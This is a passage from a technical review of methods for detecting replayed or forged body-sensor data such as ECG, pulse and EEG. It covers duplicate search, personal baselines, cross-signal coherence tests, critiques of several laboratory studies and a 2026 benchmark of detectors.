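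Attestation usually assumes an honest owner and an outside attacker. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, considers the opposite case, in which the person producing the evidence is the one likely to cheat. Software records an author's typing rhythm and produces a checkpoint about every 30 seconds. Each checkpoint includes a hash of the previous one (a short code computed from its contents) and the result of a deliberately slow calculation that extra processors can't speed up. Faking an hour of evidence therefore takes about an hour. A heart monitor with such a chain would stop an insurance customer from producing a month of exercise data in one evening, but not from playing back a recorded run at normal speed.

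If the customer plays a recording of the heartbeat from last week's run into the electrodes, a signing sensor still numbers each packet, adds the correct time, answers any challenge and signs the result. The signed timestamp correctly records when the measurement was made, even though the heartbeat is a week old. Similarly, a signing camera pointed at a screen produces a validly signed picture of whatever the screen shows. A challenge can test what is in front of the sensor only if it passes through the body or the scene, as a random physical probe does.

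### Searching for copies

The receiver can also compare new measurements with all those it has stored. This requires no support from the sensor, and it can detect a recording even if it arrives with a new counter value and a valid signature.

Storing a hash of each window is enough to detect exact copies. At 32 bytes per hash, a year of ten-second windows takes about 100 megabytes. The raw signal would take nearly 8 gigabytes at 125 samples a second and two bytes per sample.

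If the attacker's recording starts one sample later than the stored windows, none of the hashes will match. The receiver can solve this by storing hashes of consecutive windows but hashing the most recent window of the incoming stream at every sample. Any 20 seconds of replay then contain at least one complete stored window. Flat stretches of signal need an exception, because a detached electrode may produce the same numbers every time.

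Exact hashing detects only copies inserted after the digitiser. A recording played to the electrodes passes through the amplifier and digitiser again and picks up new noise, so its samples differ from the stored ones.

To find near copies, the receiver can use the z-normalised distance. It subtracts each window's mean, divides by the standard deviation, and takes the ordinary straight-line distance between the results. For windows of m samples with correlation r, this comes to

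d = √(2m(1 − r))

Changing the volume of a recording or adding a constant to it leaves d at zero. For ten seconds of ECG at 125 samples a second, m is 1,250, and two unrelated windows are about 50 apart. A noisy copy is about 11 from the original if the noise has a tenth of the signal's power, and about 27 if it has the same power. But two genuine windows from one person can also be much closer than 50, because beats at a steady pulse have nearly the same shape and may line up. A safe threshold therefore depends on how regular the wearer's heartbeat is.

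Searching a long history this way is fast. *100 Time Series Data Mining Questions (with answers!)*, a collection of worked examples from Keogh's Lab, a research group that develops such tools, includes an exact search of 67 million points that took seconds on an old machine. That many points is equivalent to about six days of this ECG. Keeping only one point in 64 made the search about 50 times faster and gave almost the same location. That shortcut wouldn't work here, because it would leave fewer than two samples per heartbeat.

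### The matrix profile

An insurer auditing a year of exercise data needs to find any repeats without knowing where to look. The matrix profile gives the distance from each window in the record to the most similar window elsewhere in it. To calculate it, a program measures the distance from each window to every other window that doesn't overlap it and keeps the smallest. Low values mark repeats, and high values mark unusual stretches. *Calculating the matrix profile from noisy data* (2023) explains that a local minimum can reveal a near match even if its value is above zero.

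The method also finds many repeats that occur naturally. Keogh's Lab ran it on an hour of eye-movement recordings from a sleeping patient, looking for repeated patterns four seconds long. The data looked like noise, but within seconds the program found pairs of almost identical stretches. One of the patterns closely resembled the trace of an eye blink. A fraud detector that flagged every strong repeat would have wrongly flagged this recording as replayed.

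A variation of the search that compares two records could show whether two customers have submitted the same run. The lab demonstrates this with music by finding the bass line that Vanilla Ice took from Queen. Another variation compares a record with a stretched or compressed copy of itself, which can reveal a replay at a different speed. In recordings of insect behaviour, the lab found a pattern that took 20 seconds once and 40 seconds another time. Each stretching factor needs its own search, though, and each extra search raises the chance of an innocent match.

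### When a match is a coincidence

The number of genuine windows that match by chance depends on how much information a window contains. Suppose a tracker stores one heart-rate value per minute, rounded to one of eight equally likely levels. Each value then carries 3 bits, and a window of ten values carries 30 bits if the values are independent. That makes 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible windows.

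A year contains 52,560 such windows and therefore 52,560 × 52,559 / 2, or about 1.38 billion, pairs. The expected number of identical pairs is

1.38 billion / 1.07 billion ≈ 1.3

One honest wearer should produce about one exact repeat a year by chance. A company that pooled a year of records from 100 such people and compared every window with every other would find about 12,900 repeats, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of windows.

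By contrast, a ten-second window of raw ECG at 125 samples per second contains 1,250 samples. If sensor noise makes the last 2 bits of each sample unpredictable, the window has 2,500 random bits. A year of these windows forms about 5 trillion pairs, and the expected number of exact matches is around 10⁻⁷⁴⁰. An exact repeat is therefore practically always a copy or a technical fault, such as a packet that the radio sent twice.

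Both results assume that the bits are independent, but successive heart rates are not. A pulse of 58 is likely to be near 58 a minute later. If the values were normally distributed, with each minute depending only on the one before and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the expected number of matches in genuine data would rise by a factor of (1 − 0.8²)^(−9/2), or about 99, from 1.3 a year to roughly 130. Long quiet nights would probably add more. The ECG result is much safer, because even if only 50 of the 2,500 bits were independent, the expected number of matches in a year would be only 0.004.

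Other calculations in this field also depend on independence. Condrey measured a correlation of 0.111 between successive checkpoints in typing data and, to allow for it, counts 120 checkpoints as only about 96. Sohankar Esfahani suggests that a brainwave login with a false-acceptance rate of 5% could require three successes in a row, which would cut the rate to 0.0125% if the attempts were independent. In the experiment behind that proposal, ten people tried to get into each other's accounts, and one was responsible for 7 of the 15 false acceptances. Someone whose signal resembles the owner's may well succeed three times in a row.

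Allowing for small differences produces many more chance matches between heart-rate windows. If two values count as equal when they are in the same or neighbouring levels, the probability that they match rises from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 3. The expected number of matching windows then rises from 1.3 a year to about 32,000, even if the values are independent. For ECG, a tolerant comparison has to ignore the noise bits that made exact matches so convincing, leaving only the shape and timing of the beats to compare.

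A receiver can be somewhat more certain that data was replayed if it looks for runs of matches. If someone replays two hours of heart-rate data, 12 windows in a row will match 12 stored windows in the same order, while coincidental matches are more likely to be scattered. This check therefore catches long replays more easily than short ones.

### Brainwave templates with added noise

An attacker who expects a search for copies may alter the recording slightly. *A residual feature-based replay attack detection approach for brainprint biometric systems* (Gui, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studies this attack on systems that identify people by their EEG. The attacker takes a user's stored template and adds a little noise. To defend against this, a neural network first identifies the person, and then a second classifier, which combines several models, examines the noise residual for signs of tampering.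 The paper reports that the method detects these attacks effectively and keeps identification accuracy rather high.

Here, a noise residual is what remains of a signal after removing its smooth, predictable part, not the prediction error of a control system. The project's poster, *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Brain Biometrics* (Jin, Laszlo and Xu, 2017), shows first-order and second-order residuals feeding the detector. In signal processing, these terms usually mean the differences between neighbouring samples and the differences between those differences. Taking differences can make noise stand out from the brainwave. For example, if a brainwave of 10 cycles a second, sampled 160 times a second, contains random noise with a tenth of its power, the noise is 1.3 times as powerful as the wave in the first differences and 26 times as powerful in the second. Noise confined to the brainwave's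 own frequencies would stand out much less.

An unaltered replay lacks the added noise that this kind of detector relies on. Catching it requires comparing the input with stored signals. Sohankar Esfahani simulated this with recordings from 106 people, using one electrode and frequencies from 8 to 13 Hz. The system rejected any input that was too close to a stored signal, either in its samples or in features computed from them. It then checked whether the input matched the claimed person.

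Exact replays never succeeded, because their distance from the stored copy is zero, but altered and synthetic copies sometimes did. The thesis tried 30 combinations of features and classifiers and focused on those whose false-acceptance and false-rejection rates averaged below 25%. Seven of these accepted at most 5% of recordings with added broadband noise. Three of the seven also withstood noise limited to the 8–13 band, and one of those three withstood synthetic signals that a model had predicted from the stolen recording. A model that generated the signal's frequencies got past all of them, with success rates between 8% and 38%. Weak recognition was part of the problem, since even the best combination had an average error of 19% without any attack.

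The thesis then describes classifiers trained to detect the alterations directly. The best one made no errors on ten-second windows when tested against 42 kinds of noisy and synthetic input. It used the finest scale of a wavelet transform, which isolates rapid changes much as second differences do. Detection was probably easier than it would be in practice. The genuine signals had gone through the 8–13 filter, which left almost no high frequencies to hide broadband noise. Classifiers trained on both kinds of noise averaged 3.4% error across all attacks, while those trained only on the band-limited kind averaged 20%.

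None of the 42 attacks was an unaltered recording. Sohankar Esfahani left replay out of this part of the work because there is no standalone way to tell how old a brain signal is.

### Recordings that are new to the defender

Duplicate search cannot detect the first use of a recording that never passed through the defender's system. An attacker can record someone with separate electrodes, and a dishonest wearer can record a run on a second device and submit it later. Duplicate rejection can therefore at best limit each recording to a single use. That would hinder a customer who needs a new workout every day, but it would not stop an impostor who has to unlock a device only once.

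The recording may not have to come from the person being impersonated. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) tested EEG authentication on people at rest and found that the systems accepted 81% to 90% of unmodified recordings from other people. They still accepted 35% to 49% at thresholds that balanced false acceptances against false rejections. An attacker could therefore use almost any recording made with a compatible electrode arrangement, including one the defender has never stored. Systems based on rapidly flashed images or imagined movements did not have this weakness.

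Storing more past data helps detect replays of recordings that do pass through the system. Sohankar Esfahani suggests either replacing a user's stored features with the latest accepted set or keeping every accepted set. Only the second option would catch a thief who intercepted one login and replayed it after the user's next login.

But keeping the full history creates a store of sensitive data. Bagley and colleagues cite work showing that newer machine-learning methods can re-identify supposedly anonymous ECG recordings. They argue that retention rules should reflect what software will be able to infer by the end of the storage period, which is hard to predict. A thief who copied the history would also have genuine recordings to replay against other systems.

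Storing hashes instead of signals reduces this risk for raw ECG, but it also makes it impossible to search for near copies. It does little for the heart-rate windows, because there are only about a billion possible windows. A computer can hash them all and look up which one produced each stored value, unless the hash also depends on a secret key.

Cryptography may let a verifier check data without collecting them. In Condrey's design, the writer's computer proves that the typing features fall within the normal human range and reveals only whether each checkpoint passes. The verifier also cannot tell whether two sessions came from the same person. This protects the writer, but it leaves the verifier with no history to search for repeated data.

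## Laboratory studies on body signals: distributions, personal profiles and paired signals

If the defender has never stored a replayed recording, a detector can't find a matching copy and has to examine the signal itself. It can compare a short stretch of the signal, called a window, with genuine data in general, with the wearer's own history, or with a second signal from the same body. Most laboratory studies of these methods take published recordings of patients or volunteers, alter some of them in software, and measure how many altered windows a detector catches.

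### Distribution checks

The crudest distribution check is a range limit. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) lists limits for hospital monitors, under which a heart rate is plausible if it lies between 20 and 300 beats per minute and differs by at most 5 from the previous reading. The limits have to be this wide to fit every patient. They expose broken sensors and careless forgeries, but an attacker could turn a dangerous heart rate of 130 into a harmless 70 in twelve steps while staying within the limits.

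Finer checks describe each window by a set of features. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins compute ten for each signal. Some describe the distribution of the values, such as the mean, the standard deviation, skewness (how far the values lean to one side) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). Others come from the spectrum, which shows how the signal's power divides among frequencies. One of these is spectral entropy, usually written

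H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

where pᵢ is the share of the power at the i-th of N frequencies. H is 0 if one frequency has all the power and 1 if all have equal shares. A steady pulse has a low value and random noise a high one.

A two-sample distance compares two whole sets of values instead of summaries. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of genuine values at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the values under test. For the pulse offset of 0.2 beats per minute discussed earlier, D approaches 0.08 as the samples grow. Two genuine samples of n independent values differ by more than about 1.36√(2/n) in 5% of cases, so the offset doesn't stand out until each sample has roughly 580 values. D also takes no account of order. Shuffling the samples in an ECG window leaves it unchanged, even though the result no longer looks anything like a heartbeat.

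An isolation forest combines many features without assuming a particular distribution. The program picks a feature at random, splits the training windows at a random value, and repeats this until each window is alone. Unusual windows end up alone after few splits. The score of a window is

2^(−h/c)

where h is its average number of splits over many such trees and c is the average expected for trees of that size. For trees built from 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that is alone after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5.

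Neural networks can learn what genuine data look like without being given a list of features. An autoencoder compresses each window into a few numbers, rebuilds the window from them, and uses the rebuilding error as its score. A forecasting network predicts the next values and uses the prediction error. Both approaches rely on false data being harder to rebuild or predict than genuine data, and often they are not. A flat line from a detached electrode is very easy to rebuild, and a replayed heartbeat is as easy as a live one. In the benchmark by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, such methods did little better than chance against replay.

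### Training on examples of false data

The methods above need only genuine data for training, but DSTAN-Med also learns from labelled examples of false data. It is a neural network with two parallel paths, one that compares the sensors with each other and one that compares different moments in the window. Hasan and colleagues tested it on vital signs from 3,643 intensive-care patients, on 22,317 records of continuous hospital waveforms, and on 15 healthy volunteers who wore chest and wrist sensors. They used six signals from each source and altered one at a time with a spike, a frozen value, a slow drift or a constant offset. They link spikes and frozen values to replay, but none of the attacks inserted a recorded stretch of signal.

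With the smallest alterations, DSTAN-Med detected 73.3% of attacked windows in the vital signs, 72.5% in the waveforms and 68.2% in the volunteers' data. The best competitor, TranAD, a network that flags data it reconstructs badly, detected 65.6%, 64.2% and 60.8%. On the vital signs, an autoencoder detected 55.0%, an isolation forest 39.9%, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the genuine data, 37.2%.

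None of these competitors had trained on the attacks, so DSTAN-Med's labelled examples probably explain at least part of its lead. Comparisons between versions of the network are more informative about the design. In a test with mixed attacks, the complete network caught 88.6%, while a version that compared only sensors caught 76.7% and one that compared only moments caught 79.4%.

The paper reports no false-alarm rate, only precision, the share of alerts that are true, which was 87.6% for the vital signs. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, and here they were very common. A new attack had a 5% chance of starting at each reading, and the smallest attacks lasted up to ten readings. A 15-reading window counts as attacked if any of its readings is false. If the researchers followed this procedure as written, around 60% of the windows contained false data, and the reported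 precision corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

Unusually, DSTAN-Med also uses range limits to cancel alarms. A filter cancels any alarm the network raises while all the current readings and their latest changes are within the limits. This should cancel many correct alarms, since a slow drift or a small offset usually stays within such wide limits. But the reported share of attacks caught was slightly higher with the filter (88.6%) than without it (88.4%). A filter that only cancels alarms can't raise that share, so the difference must have another cause, such as random variation between training runs. Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker could not keep a useful forgery within the limits without knowing the patient's current state. This seems to conflict with their threat model, in which the attacker knows the plausible ranges and can stay inside them.

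### Normal for the population but not for the wearer

A profile-consistency test checks readings against the wearer's own limits, which can be much narrower than the population's. In *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 33 million daily resting heart rates from 92,457 Fitbit wearers in the United States. The wearers' personal averages had a mean of 65.5 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 7.7. A typical person's daily values varied around their own average with a standard deviation of only about 3.

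Suppose a wearer has an average of 55, and one day the stream reports a resting heart rate of 68. Measured in standard deviations, the distance from normal is

population: (68 − 65.5) / 7.7 = 0.3

wearer: (68 − 55) / 3 = 4.3

The value is unremarkable for the population, but it should occur less than once in a century for this wearer if their daily values follow a normal distribution.

With several measurements, a detector can use the Mahalanobis distance d, defined by

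d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of new measurements, μ the wearer's averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. Suppose the wearer's resting heart rate and breathing rate usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. On one night both are one standard deviation above average, which gives d² = 1.1. On another night the heart rate is one standard deviation above average and the breathing rate one below, which gives d² = 10. Each value is equally ordinary on its own, but chance produces a combination as unusual as the second only 0.7% of the time.

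The matrix Σ also has to come from the patient's own data. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026) argues that a model of how a patient's signals relate must be specific to that patient, because people differ too much in everyday life for a general model to reveal manipulated data.

### When the baseline moves

Real daily heart rates differ from the average more often than the example suggests. Quer and colleagues counted episodes in which at least three readings within five days were more than two standard deviations above the average of the wearer's previous 20 readings. The median wearer had three such episodes in up to two years, and some had as many as 17. About 20% of wearers had at least one week in which their resting heart rate varied by 10 beats per minute or more.

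Health monitors are meant to detect some of these changes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which smartwatch heart rates revealed COVID-19 before any symptoms appeared, sometimes by nine days or more. A profile test that rejected those readings as false would discard early evidence of infection. Heart rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a rise of 13 beats per minute comes from a fever or from forged data.

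Exercise is a more predictable problem. A heart rate of 150 is normal during a run but alarming at rest, so the detector needs a separate baseline for each activity. It also needs to know the activity, usually from a motion sensor that an attacker might control too. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), a study of recognising people by their wrist pulse, suggests thresholds that adapt to rapid changes such as the move from exercise to rest. It also outlines an autoencoder trained only on the wearer's clean pulses. A looser threshold after exercise would reduce false alarms, but it would also make an attack during that period harder to detect.

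The baseline needs to update automatically to account for slow changes. Resting heart rate in the Fitbit data was about 2 beats per minute higher in early January than in late July, and fitness, ageing and medication can shift it further. If the wearer in the example had a fixed baseline from July and an alarm at two standard deviations, the seasonal change alone would raise the share of flagged days in January from about 5% to 10%.

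An updating baseline avoids this, but an attacker can lead it astray. Suppose the detector compares each day's value with the average of the previous 20 days. An attacker adds 0.1 beats per minute on the first day, 0.2 on the second, and so on. The average lags behind by 10.5 days, so after the first three weeks the false data exceed it by only about 1 beat:

0.1 × 10.5 = 1.05

This raises the share of flagged days from roughly 5% to 6%. After 100 days, the stream is 10 beats above the true value, and the detector classifies the false level as normal. By then, a detector with a fixed baseline would flag about 91% of days.

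A designer could use both a fixed and a moving baseline, or limit how far the moving one can shift in a month. But with either method, a wearer who takes up running would set off the same alarm as the attacker.

### A personal model tested on one patient

Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate personal profile in *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*. Their system works in four steps.

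1. A neural network trained on one patient's clean data predicts the next reading of eight measurements, such as pulse, blood pressure and skin temperature, from the last ten readings.
2. The system computes the residual for each reading that arrives.
3. For every stretch of 30 residuals, it computes 18 features. These cover the size and trend of the residuals, changes in the correlations between sensors, sudden jumps, and whether each residual resembles the one before.
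4. A second network, trained on labelled attacks, classifies the result.

The data came from one monitored person. The researchers inserted 40 artificial attacks of five kinds, each 30 to 80 readings long. The first two kinds were a slow drift and a constant offset. In the third, an attacker with a copy of the prediction network used its output to hide an offset. The fourth made one sensor drift while related sensors stayed the same, and the fifth shifted several related sensors together. The researchers trained the system on 25 of the attacks and tested it on the other 15.

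The detector caught 97.3% of attacked windows with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. An isolation forest given the same residuals caught 81.2% with a false-alarm rate of 35.1%, and a method based on reconstruction error caught 39.1% with a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. A simple threshold on the residuals flagged 99.5% of genuine windows, which suggests that nobody had tuned it.

These competitors had no labelled attacks to learn from. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, was trained on labelled attacks using the same 18 features, and it caught 86.7% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the features and labelled examples, and less from the final neural network.

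The value of the personal model is harder to judge. The experiment used only one patient, so it can't show that a personal model works better than a general one. The prediction network was only 7.4% more accurate than assuming that each reading would equal the last. When Alkhammash and colleagues removed the network and computed the 18 features from the raw readings, the F1 score, an average of precision and detection rate, fell from 94.3% to 54.6%. They didn't try replacing the network's residuals with the changes between consecutive readings, which are the errors of that simple guess. Doing so might have preserved most of the benefit without any model of the patient.

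The attacks were also less stealthy than their names suggest. The researchers smoothed the data before inserting the attacks, and the average change from one smoothed reading to the next was about 0.04 standard deviations. The "stealthy drift" added 0.06 standard deviations at every reading, always in the same direction. The constant offset grew to two standard deviations within 8 to 20 readings, several times faster than the signals normally moved. Any altered reading less than half a standard deviation from its true value was labeled normal, so missing it did not count as an error.

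To protect the baseline, the system trains the prediction network once, on clean data, and does not update it during monitoring. But each received reading, true or false, feeds into the next prediction, so a slower drift in the readings could shift the predictions too. A model for daily use would also have to work weeks after its training, and the experiment provides little evidence of how the system would handle changes in the patient. According to Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, the whole dataset comes from a single session, and the test periods were scattered among the training periods.

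### Comparing one part of a window with another

A detector can avoid a stored baseline by checking whether a window is internally consistent. Xin, Phoha and Salekin (2022), in *Combating False Data Injection Attacks on Human-Centric Sensing Applications*, studied attackers who replace only part of each window with another person's data. This could make a walking patient appear to be jogging. It also helps the attacker get past systems that check the wearer's identity. One gait-recognition system rejected 87% of windows from the wrong person but only 56% of half-forged windows.

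The detector cuts a ten-second window into nine overlapping segments and forms all 36 pairs. A neural network scores how likely the two segments in each pair are to come from the same person. The window passes if every score is above 0.5. The detector needs no earlier data from the wearer, and none of the people in the test set had appeared in training.

Xin and colleagues made the false windows from three public datasets, forging between 10% and 90% of each window. For comparison, they trained a conventional neural network on the same task.

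| Data | People | Caught | False alarms | Conventional network: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait, from a phone's motion sensor | 96 | 84.6% | 4.8% | 72.2% | 10.8% |
| Everyday activities, from a phone | 51 | 81–92% | 6–11% | 75–93% | 9–27% |
| Pulse, from a wristband | 15 | 97.5% | 0.9% | 94.9% | 7.9% |

The pulse result looks the best but is probably the least informative. The wearer's own pulse was recorded at rest, while the forged parts came from people under stress, so the detector could have succeeded by detecting stress rather than identifying the wearer. The activity data show a similar effect. The detector caught 92% of windows with jogging inserted into walking, but only 82% of those with stair climbing inserted, which is more similar to walking. This raises the question of whether the detector would also flag genuine data if the wearer started running halfway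 through a window.

Using many pairs helps less than it might seem. In the gait data, the network recognised 46% of mismatched pairs. If about a tenth of a window is forged, 14 of the 36 pairs are mismatched. With independent errors, the detector would miss all of them in only one window out of 6,000:

(1 − 0.463)¹⁴ ≈ 0.00016

In the experiment it missed about one in five, partly because a one-second forgery fills at most half of any two-second segment. The same dependence between errors also reduces false alarms. The network wrongly flagged about 1% of matching pairs. If those errors were independent, they would cause false alarms in 32% of genuine windows, but the observed rate was 4.8%.

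An entirely forged window contains no mismatch. Xin and colleagues leave that case to the identity check, which can detect another person's data but not a replay of the wearer's own.

### Signals with a common cause

A coherence test between an ECG and a pulse sensor can use beat times. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins compare the two heart rates, check that a pulse follows each electrical beat within 80 to 600 milliseconds, and measure how much this delay varies. They express each discrepancy in standard deviations from normal and add up those that are higher than usual.

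When there are no clear beats to match, a detector can measure agreement at each frequency f:

C(f) = |Sxy(f)|² / (Sxx(f) · Syy(f))

Sxx and Syy are the power of the two signals at that frequency, and Sxy is the part they share, averaged over several stretches of data. C is 1 if the signals keep a fixed relationship and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *Know Me by My Pulse* proposes such a test for a watch. Each pulse moves the wrist very slightly, so the watch's motion sensor should detect the same rhythm as its optical sensor. Walking would mask such a small movement. The paper outlines the idea but does not test it.

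In *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems*, Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2018) checked ECG against arterial blood pressure. They assumed an attacker could alter the ECG signal but not the blood pressure signal. Their method turns the relationship between the two signals into an image.

1. The program takes three seconds of both signals and scales each to the range from 0 to 1.
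2. It plots the ECG against the blood pressure. Each heartbeat draws a loop whose shape depends on the form of both waves and on the delay between them.
3. It lays a 50-by-50 grid over the plot and marks every cell that contains a point, which gives an image of 2,500 zeros and ones.
4. It reconstructs the image twice, once from ten patterns typical of the wearer's genuine data and once from ten patterns typical of the wearer's blood pressure paired with other people's ECGs.
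5. If the second reconstruction is closer to the image, it raises an alarm.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of 33 people, 12 healthy and 21 with heart-rhythm disorders, using ten minutes of data per person. Cross-validation within those ten minutes gave an accuracy of 98.5%, with genuine and altered windows weighted equally, and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. On 25 minutes of later data, the detectors caught 99.5% of windows in which the ECG came from another of the 33 people, and 98.9% when it came from 64 people outside the training data. They caught 98.2% of windows with artificial ECGs that imitated the wearer's own wave shape and heart-rate statistics.

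On the later data, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.8%, or about 45 false alarms an hour per patient. Cai and Venkatasubramanian regard this as acceptable because a missed attack could be far more harmful than a needless check. A nurse with ten such patients would get a false alarm every eight seconds on average. The rate was also measured on fairly clean data, since the researchers had discarded the first 15 minutes of each recording because of artefacts.

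They compared the new detector with two of their own earlier ones. One, for altered beat timing, had a lower false-alarm rate, 2.4%, but needed an hour of training data and five minutes of signal for each decision. The other, for altered wave shape, worked in three seconds with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but missed about 10% of ECGs swapped among the 33 people. The new method therefore catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. When the ECG was the trusted signal instead, the new method caught 99.3% of swapped blood-pressure windows, with a false-alarm rate of 6.0%.

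The artificial ECGs had the wearer's wave shape and average heart rate, but their beats didn't coincide with those in the blood pressure signal. The detector's success against them suggests that it relies heavily on timing. If so, it might also catch a replay of the wearer's own ECG whose beats are out of step. Cai and Venkatasubramanian did not test this, because they assumed that the attacker had no access to the patient's past recordings. An attacker who could read the blood pressure as it arrived could line up the beats with it.

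Coherence tests also need personal baselines, which can drift. Cai and Venkatasubramanian expect the detector to need retraining as the patient's condition changes, more often for people with heart disease, but leave open how often. In their design, the patient must go to a secure place, such as a hospital, for each training session, which protects the baseline from false data but makes frequent updates impractical.

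### When the inventors of a test choose the attacks

In all four studies, the researchers who designed the detector also designed the attacks. Such tests can show whether a particular kind of forgery leaves a measurable trace in real body signals, which it often does, and they are a reasonable way to compare versions of one detector. But they give a biased estimate of how many real attacks a detector would catch, because the attacks tend to disturb exactly what the detector measures. For example, one of the five attacks by Alkhammash and colleagues breaks the correlation between sensors, and three of their 18 features measure changes in those correlations.

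Training on the same kinds of attack that appear in the test adds to the bias. Alkhammash and colleagues used five kinds of attack for both training and testing, and Hasan and colleagues used four. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of attack, such as a coordinated change to several sensors, would lie outside what their network had learned. A better test would leave one kind out of training and check whether the detector still catches it. The test with artificial ECGs comes closest to this, because the detectors had trained only on swaps between real people.

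Another problem is the high share of false data in the tests. Half of the windows in the study by Xin and colleagues and 28% of those in the single-patient study contained forged data. The last column of the table shows how many alerts would be true if only 1% of windows contained false data and the detectors performed as reported.

| Study | People | False data caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts |
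|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Venkatasubramanian, ECG from unseen people | 33 | 98.9% | 3.8% | 21% |
| Xin and colleagues, gait | 96 | 84.6% | 4.8% | 15% |
| Xin and colleagues, pulse | 15 | 97.5% | 0.9% | 52% |
| Alkhammash and colleagues | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 21% |
| Hasan and colleagues, vital signs, smallest attacks | 3,643 | 73.3% | about 17% (estimated from precision) | 4% |

The detectors can't be ranked from these rows, because each was tested on different attacks and different data. The single-patient system might do better or worse than the others on their data.

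None of the four studies tested an unaltered replay of the wearer's own signal or let an attacker adjust a forgery after seeing the detector's response. Such adjustments could produce a signal that matches the wearer's profile. Alkhammash and colleagues came closest by giving one attacker a copy of the prediction network, but not the classifier that makes the decision. They accept that an attacker with full access to the patient's model could in theory produce undetectable data, but consider this beyond what a practical attacker could do.

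## A 2026 benchmark of attacks on heart recordings

In August 2026, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins published IoMT-SecAlarmBench, a benchmark that tests every detector on the same attacks (IoMT stands for Internet of Medical Things, or networked medical devices). Using the same attacks removes some of the bias that arises when each team invents its own attacks. The benchmark includes unaltered replays, which were missing from the four laboratory studies.

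The heart recordings come from a 2015 competition to reduce false alarms in intensive care. Bedside monitors from three of the largest manufacturers made the recordings, according to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, and experts judged whether each alarm was true. Each record covers the five minutes before a life-threatening alarm, and half of them continue for another 30 seconds. Of the 750 public records, 627 contain both an ECG and a PPG. The experts judged the alarm true in 231 of those 627 records and false in 396.

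### How the benchmark creates its attacks

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cut the signals into ten-second windows and chose up to two clean ones from each record, the first and the last before the alarm. This gave 1,173 windows. A program then made more than 30 altered versions of each.

The replays overwrite two seconds of signal with an earlier recording of the same patient or of someone else. Other attacks add a spike, a slow drift or a constant offset, or freeze the signal. These come in four strengths and last at most four seconds. Hasan and colleagues had used the same four types of attack, and their detector reached an AUROC of 0.951 on a mixture of them. That result does not apply to replayed recordings.

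The benchmark repeats the attacks for three kinds of attacker. One controls a single signal, such as the PPG from a separate finger sensor. Another controls both signals but alters each separately, with different timing and different source recordings. The most capable attacker alters both in a coordinated way. This attacker can replay an ECG and a PPG that were recorded together, or shift both signals in the same direction with the usual delay between heartbeat and pulse. This attacker can also stretch or compress four seconds of both signals by a factor of 1.05 to 1.35, which makes the heart appear to beat slower or faster.

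### Comparing each window with its own original

The program inserts every attack itself, so the original signal is always known. A detector can score the same ten seconds with and without the attack, and any difference between the two scores must come from the attack.

This comparison matters because the chosen windows were not typical of genuine data. One of the detectors, an LSTM autoencoder, flagged 16.5% of windows containing a replay in the PPG and only 7.0% of genuine windows. But the replayed windows scored higher than their own originals only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The detector was probably reacting mainly to something already in those windows before the attack. For example, many of them come from shortly before an alarm, when the patient may already have been getting worse.

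The isolation forest showed the same effect. Its AUROC for replays was 0.64 when the comparison included all genuine windows and 0.53 when each replay was compared with its original.

### Replays and changes of heart rate

The benchmark tests six general-purpose detectors (an isolation forest and five neural networks). All six learned only from genuine windows from 436 records. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of genuine windows in another 91 records, then tested the detectors on the remaining 100.

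At these thresholds, the detectors caught 89% to 98% of longer-lasting attacks that pushed the PPG outside its plausible range and 38% to 68% of those that stayed within it. They caught no more than 20.2% of replays. The table also includes a test of the timing between heartbeat and pulse. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC against the clean originals.

| Detector | PPG replays caught | False alarms | AUROC, PPG replay | AUROC, replay of both signals in step | AUROC, rate change |
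|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly | 20.2% | 10.6% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GDN | 18.0% | 8.2% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 16.5% | 7.0% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| TranAD | 14.8% | 8.2% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| USAD | 12.1% | 8.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Isolation forest | 9.9% | 5.0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Timing test | 7.2% | 5.6% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Replaying both signals was no harder to detect than replaying one, since detection of a single replay was already close to chance. The detectors also could not identify which signal contained the replay. A version of the isolation forest that scored each signal separately identified the attacked signal in 54% of replays, compared with 95% of attacks outside the plausible range.

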